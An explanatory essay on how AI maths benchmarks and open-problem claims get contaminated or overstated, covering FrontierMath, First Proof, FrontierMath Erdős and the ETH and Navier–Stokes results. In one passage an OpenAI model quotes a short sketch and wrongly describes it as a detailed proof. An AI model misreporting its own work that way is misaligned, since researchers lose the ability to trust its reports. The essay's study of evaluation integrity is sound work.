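Several commenters worried more that a company holding the answers could run the test as often as it liked and keep whichever version of a model did best, without training on any of the problems. The promise did not clearly cover this use. Suppose that ten equally good versions can each solve 25% of such problems, and the company tests them all on a set of 250. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. If these variations are independent, the best of the ten will score about 29% on average.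 Versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real gain would be smaller. Frequent testing also helps a company choose between designs while it is still building a model, which gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors.

Epoch's remedy was to hold out 50 of the 300 problems, giving OpenAI the statements but not the solutions. This set was still unfinished when the dispute began. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he personally believed OpenAI's 25% score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the new problems.

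Fifty problems are enough to detect a model that has memorised the other 250 answers, because it would score much lower on the fifty, but they are too few to detect mild tuning. For a model with a true success rate of 25%, the standard error on 50 problems is about 6 points, so the 4-point gain in the example could not be distinguished from chance variation. A company that has the problem statements can also pay mathematicians to solve them, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

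Even perfect secrecy would not have kept FrontierMath useful for long. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his forecast that models would reach 32% on the benchmark by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on Tier 4 as 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated.

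### First Proof: ten lemmas and their sealed answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried keeping answers secret for a much shorter time. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they published ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. They had already proved each of the ten results in about five pages or less but had not yet published the proofs.

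The organisers posted the solutions online in encrypted form on 5 February and released them on 13 February. Posting them encrypted prevented anyone else from reading them during the test, and prevented the organisers from changing them unnoticed after seeing what the AI systems produced. Solvers could use the web because the organisers believed the answers weren't available there. The lemmas' research value depended little on the test, because people had already proved them.

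Howlett (2026) reports the results in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The best public models had proved two of the ten problems in the organisers' own tests. During the open week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built networks of models that checked each other's work, and together these efforts added one more. OpenAI's internal model appeared to get five right and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. Together, the two companies solved eight at least partly. Nobody graded the proofs formally, so these totals are uncertain. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organisers, later estimated that around six to eight had been solved.

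The organisers had tried about 20 questions on AI systems and kept only those for which the systems found no earlier answer. Even so, relevant material was already online for at least three of the ten questions.

Question 1, from Martin Hairer, asks whether a probability measure from quantum field theory remains equivalent to itself after a smooth shift. The answer is no, and a note with a very short sketch of the proof had been on Hairer's homepage for some time. OpenAI's model found the note, quoted it, and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. Because the answer was public before the test began, the question was contaminated as a yes-or-no problem, but it was still usable as a request for a proof, since most of the work was in expanding the sketch and the model had not done that.

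Question 9, about algebraic relations between arrays of numbers, is a close variant of a theorem that the question's author, Joe Kileel, had published with two colleagues in 2024. He wrote that finding the paper would give a model "a warm-start". The best answer used a different argument from his and came from a run in which the model was instructed not to search the web. But the paper may still have been in the training data, so the effect of its earlier publication is uncertain.

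The clearest case is Question 10, which asks for a faster way to do a calculation on incomplete data. The model's method was better than the encrypted answer by Tammy Kolda, who wrote the question. She then ran her own web search and found the method's main idea in an older paper that the model had not cited. The result is therefore poor evidence that the model can invent a method. It is still good evidence that the model can help a researcher, and Kolda plans to borrow from its solution. Questions 9 and 10 were also the two that the public models had answered correctly. Encryption protected the authors' copies of the answers, but not the same ideas elsewhere in the literature.

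Human help was a second weakness. Howlett lists several possible reasons for the gap between the companies and everyone else, including better unreleased models, better supporting software and undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said that its process involved "absolutely no human intervention". OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts, and that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. If a model proves a lemma in 30% of its attempts, and a person who can recognise a correct proof picks the best of three, the success rate rises to 66%.

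### What changed in the second batch

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers of First Proof had found some solutions to the first batch almost impossible to check, and could not always tell how much of the work people had done. For the second batch, they set up a foundation and ran every test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages.

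The organisers tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June 2026. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times to divide up a problem and check the work. Each system had one attempt and 24 hours, with no human input. The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide their origin. Thirty specialists then met at Harvard to review them, and two or three read each solution. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or fit for rejection. The top two ratings counted as a pass.

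Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. On one of them, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. Querying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro once per problem cost $117 in total, while the most expensive harness cost $4,799.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The test addressed a narrower question, however, because the organisers accepted only publicly available models. They did not test the internal systems that had done so well in February, and the gap that Howlett described remained unexplained.

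The mathematicians who contributed each problem also stated in advance how new and how difficult their argument was. These statements were useful for Problem 2, from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. In 2025 he had published a proof that a paper Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The problem asked for the same bound under different rules about how the strip may stretch. Schwartz wrote that a solver would have to either find a new proof or recognise his paper and translate its argument. He had worked on the original problem on and off for about four years, but expected a good graduate student who knew his solution to solve the new version fairly quickly.

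Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof. Two of them even reused his labels for the parts of the figure without citing his paper. His sealed answer had not leaked, but most of the method had already been published, as he had warned. The passes therefore show that the systems can adapt a known argument, but give little evidence of whether they could have found it.

On Problem 3, by contrast, a harness called ProofCouncil probably had not seen the sealed answer, because it missed the central idea. The problem concerns a weighted sum of coin flips that each come up heads with probability p, and asks for which p the sum reaches its average value with probability at least p. The sealed human solution relies on a link to an almost 40-year-old conjecture and proves the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that link and proved the inequality for other values instead, including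 a family, p = 2/k for whole numbers k of at least 6, that the referees thought was new.

### A third batch, and what happens to old ones

For the third batch, in October 2026, the limit on proofs rose to 12 pages and a wrong answer could score below zero, so leaving a blank was better than guessing. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. Costs had dropped to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra. An entry built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved none.

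Both leading entries' scores had risen by two problems since June. With only ten problems in each batch, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. The scores also don't estimate the share of all research lemmas that AI can prove, since the organisers look for problems that resist standard approaches. For example, the models used to screen the second batch had solved none of its ten problems.

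However, Astra's seven successes make it unlikely that leaked answers account for most of the rise in FrontierMath scores. OpenAI owned most of the FrontierMath problems but had no access to the First Proof answers, and its model did well on both.

Once First Proof publishes a batch, the problems are no longer a fair test for any system that can search the web. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused 16 of the second batch's AI proofs to test whether models could find the errors in them. Because the referees' reports were online, the researchers had to block First Proof's website and the code-sharing site GitHub, then check which pages the models had visited. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a rerun of the third batch without web access. The researchers also had to remove the authors'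 advance statements from the problem pages because those statements give away parts of the solutions. These precautions work only for models whose training cutoff comes before the batch's release.

### Where a secret can still escape

Testing a model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Before the first batch, the organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' chats. They knew that Google would still keep the questions for three days and OpenAI for 30, with longer periods for some chats. The sealed answers never went to either company, so staff who saw the questions could at most have started working on them early.

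In the second batch, contributors could discuss their problems with a model only under "zero data retention", which means that the provider deletes each query once it has replied. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest OpenAI model in the later test, was not available on those terms, so the organisers could not use it to screen the problems. OpenAI did receive the questions during the test, but this mattered little because First Proof published them on 10 June anyway. It would matter more for a benchmark that testers use repeatedly, because a company could keep the questions from one test and use them to improve its next model.

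People can leak answers too. An expert had checked each human proof before the second batch began, so at least one person besides the authors knew each solution. Contributors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The 30 referees were a smaller risk because they started reading three days after the last test ended. Like FrontierMath, which had accepted money from OpenAI, First Proof accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it disclosed them in its report and gave the donors no early access.

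Old drafts and talks are the hardest to control because authors forget them, as the note on Hairer's homepage shows. In the preliminary AI tests for the second batch, one problem turned out to follow immediately from a published result, and for another a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. Such tests could still miss an argument that an author had explained at a seminar and a listener had written up in different terms. But an old draft does not always compromise a problem. Guth's geometry problem came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoctoral researcher, and no system solved it.

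### A private store or a public exam

Organisers who want to compare this year's models with next year's on the same questions have to keep those questions private. IMProofBench, a collection of research-level problems that require written proofs, follows this approach. In *IMProofBench*, a 2025 plan for the project, Schmitt proposes to keep most problems confidential and within academia and to publish a small sample. Companies would have to agree not to retain the questions, and contributors would see only part of the collection. The files would carry a canary string. Where possible, the team would run downloadable models on its own computers to avoid sending questions elsewhere.

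Keeping problems secret could leave a useful idea unpublished for as long as the benchmark is in use. The plan also lets contributors withdraw a problem if they find that it leads to publishable research. The withdrawn problem may then join the public sample.

Schmitt argues that the need for expert graders is a safeguard, because a company with a stolen copy of the problems still couldn't grade its own model's proofs automatically. FrontierMath lacks this safeguard because its short answers, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues point out, suit automatic training as well as automatic grading. But IMProofBench also includes short sub-questions that a program can check. Its organisers hope to hand some of the grading to AI, and the safeguard will weaken as AI grading improves.

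The risk of a leak also grows with each round of testing. If each round had a 2% chance of leaking the problems (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in 20 rounds would be 33%. IMProofBench plans to let models search the web during the test, and a search query can reveal part of a question to an outside company.

Cruz and Aji instead propose a public exam called an LLM Olympiad. Participants would know the rules in advance, but not the problems or the types of task. They would submit their systems before anyone outside a small committee saw the problems. The organisers would run every entry with the same software and afterwards release all the tasks and scoring code.

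The committee would publish a hash of the encrypted file to show that nobody had altered the exam in the meantime. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. Freezing the entries is meant to stop companies from trying many versions and reporting the best. Cruz and Aji cite a case in which one provider tested up to 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before releasing a model. For a model that stays on its owner's servers, though, the organisers could rely only on the company's commitment not to change the version.

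First Proof's later batches already work much like this, except that entrants know the problems will come from research mathematics. The main practical differences between the four tests are as follows.

| | Who has the answers before a test | What outsiders can inspect | Can the same questions fairly test later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of the problems it commissioned | 12 sample problems | Yes, unless they leak |
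| IMProofBench (as planned) | Contributors, reviewers and organisers | The methods and a small sample | Yes, unless they leak |
| First Proof, second batch | Authors, reviewers and organisers | Everything, after the test | No |
| LLM Olympiad (proposal) | Task authors and a small committee | Everything, after the test | No |

Inspection matters because test builders make mistakes. Schmitt puts the usual share of wrong answers in AI benchmarks at 5% to 10%. When a benchmark is kept private, only people with access can find the errors, and everyone else has to trust the scores. With First Proof, any mathematician can read the problems, the proofs and the referees' reports, and judge whether a pass on the Möbius band problem should count. The drawback is that each round's ten problems can't be reused once they are public.

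Those problems are scarce. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Each of the later batches also needed about 30 expert referees. First Proof plans its fourth batch for January 2027. A separate Epoch AI collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has no answers to keep secret because it uses questions that nobody has yet solved.

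## 2025 to 2026: unsolved problems as tests, and solving them a second time

The answer to an unsolved problem cannot leak, because no proof exists for a model to train on, a search engine to return, or a sponsor to hold. First Proof needed encryption and confidentiality promises to get this protection for a few days, whereas an open problem has it until it is solved. Adamczewski and Bloom add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that success on an open problem needs less interpretation. Solving one is already research, whereas a high score on solved problems is only a sign that a system might be able to do research.

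Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many of the open problems that people first tried on AI systems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began to list all of Erdős's problems on a website. By September 2026 the site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### Problems that only looked open

In October 2025, senior figures at OpenAI, including Kevin Weil, claimed on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved Erdős problems. Mathematicians quickly corrected them. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in old research papers, and that Weil and his colleagues deleted their posts.

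They had misunderstood the word "open", which Bloom applies to a problem when he knows of no solution. If someone finds an old solution, he changes the entry to solved and cites the paper. Weil has since said that it is often enough to find answers that exist but have been forgotten. That is a fair point about usefulness, but the announcement had credited GPT-5 with solving the problems itself.

Even a small share of mislabelled problems can account for most of the reported solutions. Suppose that 5% of the 652 listed problems, about 33, have published solutions that were forgotten, and that a system finds all of these but can solve only 1% of the truly open problems, about six. (Both percentages are invented.) Its developer could announce 39 solutions, 33 of which came from searching the literature.

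Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems. He lists literature searches by AI separately from AI solutions. He also separates solutions with no known comparable earlier work from those for which a later search found some. A solution can therefore lose its status as the first long after it is announced.

Many cases are less clear than the one in October 2025. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, treat contamination by earlier literature as a matter of degree. A model may reproduce a published solution, at one extreme, or it may combine known results and techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, partly for this reason. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and mathematicians had forgotten them until his website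 revived them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

### A benchmark that shrinks with each success

Epoch AI made a more selective collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The launch announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, presented a pilot set of 14 problems, and the collection later grew to 50. The mathematicians who contributed the problems sorted them into four tiers of significance: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance and breakthrough. They also estimated how many people had seriously tried to solve each problem (from 2–4 to 50–100) and how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of solving it (from a few weeks to ten years). Many contributors thought their time estimates might be no better than noise.

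Because the problems had no answer key, Epoch chose ones whose solutions are hard to find but easy for a computer to check, and wrote a checking program, called a verifier, for each. One problem in the "major advance" tier asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with whole-number coefficients and roots whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, but no known technique finds one. If a system proposes a candidate, a program can quickly test it.

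Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every case. The system therefore has to submit an algorithm, which the verifier tries on numbers for which nobody has a construction yet. A pass is strong evidence of a general solution but not a proof.

In July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Some problems may also be impossible because the required object doesn't exist or is too large to check. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Epoch estimates this share at 10–40%. Failure on an impossible problem provides no evidence about a system's ability.

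Anyone can read the problems, but Epoch charges for use of the verifiers. The fees help pay for new problems, which take a lot of work to write. Epoch removes a problem once somebody has solved it, and points out that each solution "effectively reduces the number of problems in the benchmark".

The first problem solved was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had failed to prove in several attempts since. Human Progress quotes Epoch's announcement that an AI had solved it. Brian had placed it in the lowest tier. The solution is some evidence of what AI could do at the time, but it can't be compared with the performance of a model released six months later, because the problem would no longer be unsolved. Epoch accepts this limit and says that the collection won't produce a score for comparing models, only evidence of whether AI can solve problems of a given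 difficulty and significance.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Several systems can still compete fairly on an open problem if they all attempt it before anyone publishes a solution. Epoch used this approach in August 2026 with FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from his website that he considered the most difficult and interesting, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Mathematicians had studied most of them closely in recent decades, so these are much less likely than obscure problems to have a forgotten solution.

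Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a system has to prove either the statement or its negation, which avoids the need for a separate verifier. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It had no internet access, but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. These scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. An 18-page AI proof of another Erdős result grew to 1.2 million lines when others formalised it, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

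Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but Epoch didn't count it because it cost $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the meter had used those of a cheaper model. The conjecture, from 1931, is probably the oldest of the open Erdős problems. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. One example is the set 1, 2, 4, 8, which has four numbers, the largest being half of 2⁴. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra showed that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough.

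Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. Other people were also working on the problems, and in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs that settled many of them at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running list of results, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, regardless of who solved them.

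Those 17 are still safe to use with the models Epoch had tested by then, since the latest published knowledge cutoff among those models is June 2026. For later models, Epoch proposes leaving out every problem solved before the model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

Removing the 17 solved problems deals with the leak but puts the older models at a disadvantage. Astra's recorded score on the remaining 51 is zero, because everything it solved is among the 17. A new model of the same ability might solve one of the 51 by luck and appear to be better. Luck matters because Astra needed three attempts to get a single success on each of two problems. Epoch could correct for this by running the older models again on the 51 problems, if those models are still available from their developers.

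If a later model cannot solve a problem that an earlier one solved, even after the solution has become public, Epoch takes that as a sign that the later model is weaker.

### The unit distance problem and its second solution

The unit distance problem was the most famous Erdős problem that AI had solved before this benchmark existed. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and with a well-chosen square grid the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every δ > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

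On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed the limit. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the proof as the first by an AI that would probably have been accepted by mathematics' top journal if humans alone had written it. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had no doubt that it was a milestone.

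The model had no proof to copy, but its argument used existing ideas. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the argument relies crucially on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Quanta Magazine notes that these ideas came from a distant branch of mathematics and that nobody had successfully applied them to this problem before. The result is therefore near the research end of Tao's scale and is strong evidence of the model's ability.

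Soon afterwards, Anthropic employees said that their model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* describes the method. Several isolated copies of the model received the problem and developed approaches. One copy then summarised these approaches for further copies, which worked independently. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, prepared the version of the proof that Anthropic published.

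By then the proof, its method and the fact that the conjecture was false were all public. A second solution can still be good evidence of ability if the testers keep this information from the system. Ideally, it would meet five conditions:

1. The training cutoff, including any post-training, comes before the first solution became public.
2. The system has no access to the web, either directly or through its tools.
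3. Nobody tells the system that the problem is solved, or whether the conjecture is true or false.
4. The testers log every attempt and publish the number of failures.
5. The proof uses a different method from the first one.

Mythos very probably had not trained on the disproof, because preparing a large model for use takes time and the disproof had been public only briefly. Anthropic's Sholto Douglas also called the result a sign of "serious overhang", meaning that models already have mathematical abilities that nobody has used yet. That description would make no sense if Mythos had trained on the answer.

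The evidence on web access is less firm. Copies described as "isolated" may have been offline, or may only have been unable to see each other's work. With web access, a copy could have found OpenAI's proof in a single search. A log of the tools each copy used would settle the question.

Hints about whether a conjecture is true are harder to exclude. Asking for a counterexample, rather than for a proof or disproof, reveals that the conjecture is false. Merely revealing that a solution exists can also keep a system from giving up. On Epoch's pilot set, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think sometimes gave up when they identified a problem as open.

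Even with a neutral prompt, Anthropic's staff had the advantage of knowing which famous problem was within reach of a current AI model, and so where to spend their computing budget. Epoch's figures give an idea of how much money such knowledge can save. Running the whole benchmark with Astra cost about $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 each. Astra solved one of the two, problem 126, in all four of its attempts, at an average cost of about $211. Someone who already knew that Astra could solve that problem could have gone straight to it, making the solution nearly 50 times cheaper. The saving would be less certain with a different company's model, because a problem that suits one model may not suit another.

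The Decoder reports that Mythos "frequently" took a different route from OpenAI's model. This implies several successful runs, but the success rate can't be calculated without the total number of runs.

The different routes are the best evidence that Mythos wasn't copying. Using a different method is good evidence that a system did not copy the published proof, though it may still have had a hint about the answer. Mythos reportedly found OpenAI's route as well, but a matching method is weak evidence of copying, because separate runs can arrive at the same idea when there is no published proof to copy. Astra's repeated solutions on FrontierMath Erdős show how often this happens. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that Astra's two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, while its six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments and its four proofs of problem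 126 also used three.

The mathematician Daniel Litt called Mythos's result "a bit worse" than OpenAI's. Mythos could probably construct a disproof itself, but the second solution is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have found one without OpenAI's announcement.

### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 the same two companies solved another famous problem, this time with much less opportunity for a leak. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of determining whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. Better algorithms had slowed this growth, but it was still exponential.

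In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, holds that as each condition is allowed to involve more variables, the growth in work per extra variable approaches doubling. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume one of these or a similarly strong hypothesis, often to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm.

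Both companies announced refutations on 26 October. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares them. Each paper gives an algorithm whose running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O allows for a constant factor in the exponent. Because log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, the exponent is about 0.31n when n is 2^1024 and about 0.06n when n is 2^65,536. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm, with (log log n)² in place of log log n, but this algorithm is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

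The result also refutes SETH, because SETH implies ETH. Szeider explains in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that depends on either hypothesis loses its premise. The result has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated that the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 switches or conditions, which is far more than any computer can store. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result also doesn't show that P equals NP.

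Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI's release. If the date is right, Anthropic's result is not a second solution. No announcement or proof was public on 16 October, so Claude's web access and training cutoff don't matter. A private leak is also hard to imagine, since OpenAI's model found its own proof on the same day.

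| | Claude Mythos, unit distance problem | Internal Claude model, ETH |
|---|---|---|
| Was another solution public at the time? | Yes | No, by Anthropic's date |
| Did the company know that AI could solve the problem? | Yes | No, by Anthropic's date |
| Method or result compared with OpenAI's | Often a different route, sometimes the same one | Same running time |
| Main support for independence | Different routes, little time for the proof to enter training | The date of the find |

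Two companies found algorithms with the same unusual running time on the same day. They may have trained their models on the same literature and set them to work on the same famous problems, and a method often has a natural limit that everyone who uses it will reach. Anthropic's statement dates only the core algorithm. Its researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, so the final paper doesn't show exactly what the model had on 16 October.

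The only evidence for the date itself is Anthropic's statement. A company can make such a date checkable by publishing a hash of the proof on the day it finds it, as Cruz and Aji suggest for sealing an exam. For open problems, this would be an easy way to show that two solutions were independent, even if the companies announced them months apart.

### Successes without a count of failures

A first solution to an open problem shows that an AI system could solve it at least once, but not how often the system would succeed on similar problems, because that also depends on the number of failures. In his 2026 lecture, Tao observed that people announce successes and not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator, meaning that the total number of attempts is unknown.

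Epoch's extra attempts with Astra show how large the difference can be. On the five problems it solved at least once, Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%. If Epoch had published only the results for those five, Astra would have looked close to reliable. But Epoch also reported 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, and all of them failed, which brings the overall success rate down to about 7%. The cheapest solution cost $47, while all of the attempts together cost over $220,000.

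A single announcement that an AI has solved an open problem is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems its developer tried. Suppose a weak system solves 1% of the problems it tries and a strong system solves 30%. If the weak system's developer runs it on 300 problems and the strong system's developer tries only three, the weak system has a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 66% for the strong one. The weak system is therefore more likely to give its developer a truthful success to announce.

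Some researchers report how many problems they attempted as well as how many they solved. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public Lean library and settled nine, or 2.5%. Both counts need careful interpretation. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In the other three, the system had settled only some parts, or a variant, or had succeeded under one reading of an ambiguous question. The library included several versions of some problems, and its contents depended on what volunteers had chosen to formalise.

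A fixed list is a better denominator, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one purpose of Open Problems. However, the same list can produce very different rates. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra's official score was 3%, with one attempt and $300 per problem. By the end of October, people and AI systems together had solved 25% of the problems. That figure includes everything anyone tried in about two months, at any cost, so it is not the success rate of any single system.

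OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs raises the same question. If the company's system had attempted 1,000 problems, a mathematician could reasonably expect it to solve the next one of the same kind. If it had attempted 100,000, the chance would be less than 1%. The proofs would be equally correct and useful in either case.

Companies have more reason to report successes than failures, and Epoch's terms for Open Problems do little to change this. Anyone who buys access to the verifiers must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor about any success, but needn't report failed attempts. Companies do disclose some failures. Anthropic reports that when a staff member asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the model first generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and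 a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. This second session led to a new lower bound, but not to a proof of the hypothesis. The account gives a good idea of the effort behind one result, but estimating how often such an effort succeeds would also require knowing how many other problems Anthropic's staff had given Claude without getting anything worth publishing.

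## September 2026: the Navier–Stokes dispute and the loss of a problem's research value

On 3 September 2026 Terence Tao posted a thread on Mastodon about the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup or a singularity. Tao thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". OpenAI published a solution on 8 September.

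### Tao's argument of 3 September

Tao began by setting aside the practical uses of an answer. Atmospheric scientists already simulate fluids and know how far they can trust the results. A proof that blowup never happens, or a strange example in which it does, would interest them but would hardly change how they forecast the weather. Most of the problem's value must therefore come from what people learn while trying to solve it.

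Tao wrote that, until recently, the problem was on course to be one of the best examples of AI tools helping both to solve a problem and to prepare the next round of progress. The mainstream plan, which he described again on 8 September, is to use numerical simulation or machine learning to find a candidate shape for a flow that blows up, and then to prove that a true solution stays close to it. Even an unfinished attempt gives others a candidate to examine. That same week, one group released such a candidate for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The group had used AI models mainly for secondary tasks such as literature review, and had not yet proved that the candidate was stable.

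eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts and statements from those days, summarises the route to a solution that Tao warned about in his fifth message. An autonomous system with enormous computing power could run the whole search inside a company that keeps the process private. The problem would then be technically solved, but mathematics would have gained almost nothing. When people asked Tao about rumours of a real solution, he replied that he knew of none. He added that turning a productive problem into a viral post about benchmark progress has a substantial opportunity cost.

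Unlike test contamination, this harm falls on mathematicians and can occur without a leak. If a system solved the problem without any hints, testers would have the best evidence they could hope for, but the solution could still do all the damage Tao feared. The remedies also conflict, because testers want methods kept secret until the test is over, while mathematicians want to see each other's ideas early.

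In another thread from the same days, Tao imagined how the search for small gaps between prime numbers would have gone if today's AI companies had been involved. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. James Maynard soon found a different and stronger method, and a public collaboration called Polymath8 brought the figure down to 246. In Tao's alternative history, Zhang stays an adjunct lecturer and Maynard leaves the field. The thread ended with recent events. The mathematician Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240 on 31 August 2026, and on 3 and 4 September AI companies raced to announce their own improvements. The alternative history shows which losses Tao had in mind, though it can't prove they would have happened. Maynard's method and the Polymath collaboration both came after the first proof, while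 people still had plenty left to do.

### The equations and the official problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, which they treat as a continuous substance instead of a collection of molecules. In the usual notation they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f  and  ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, and the second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations.

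In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, under which proving any one of four statements solves the problem.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Smooth motion always continues |
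| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Smooth motion always continues |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth force allowed | Smooth motion can break down |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Smooth force allowed | Smooth motion can break down |

OpenAI's proof establishes C and D. It starts with a fluid at rest, applies a smooth force, and shows that the speed becomes infinite while the total energy stays finite. This does not contradict A or B, which concern a fluid with no outside force. In September it was still possible that such a fluid always flows smoothly.

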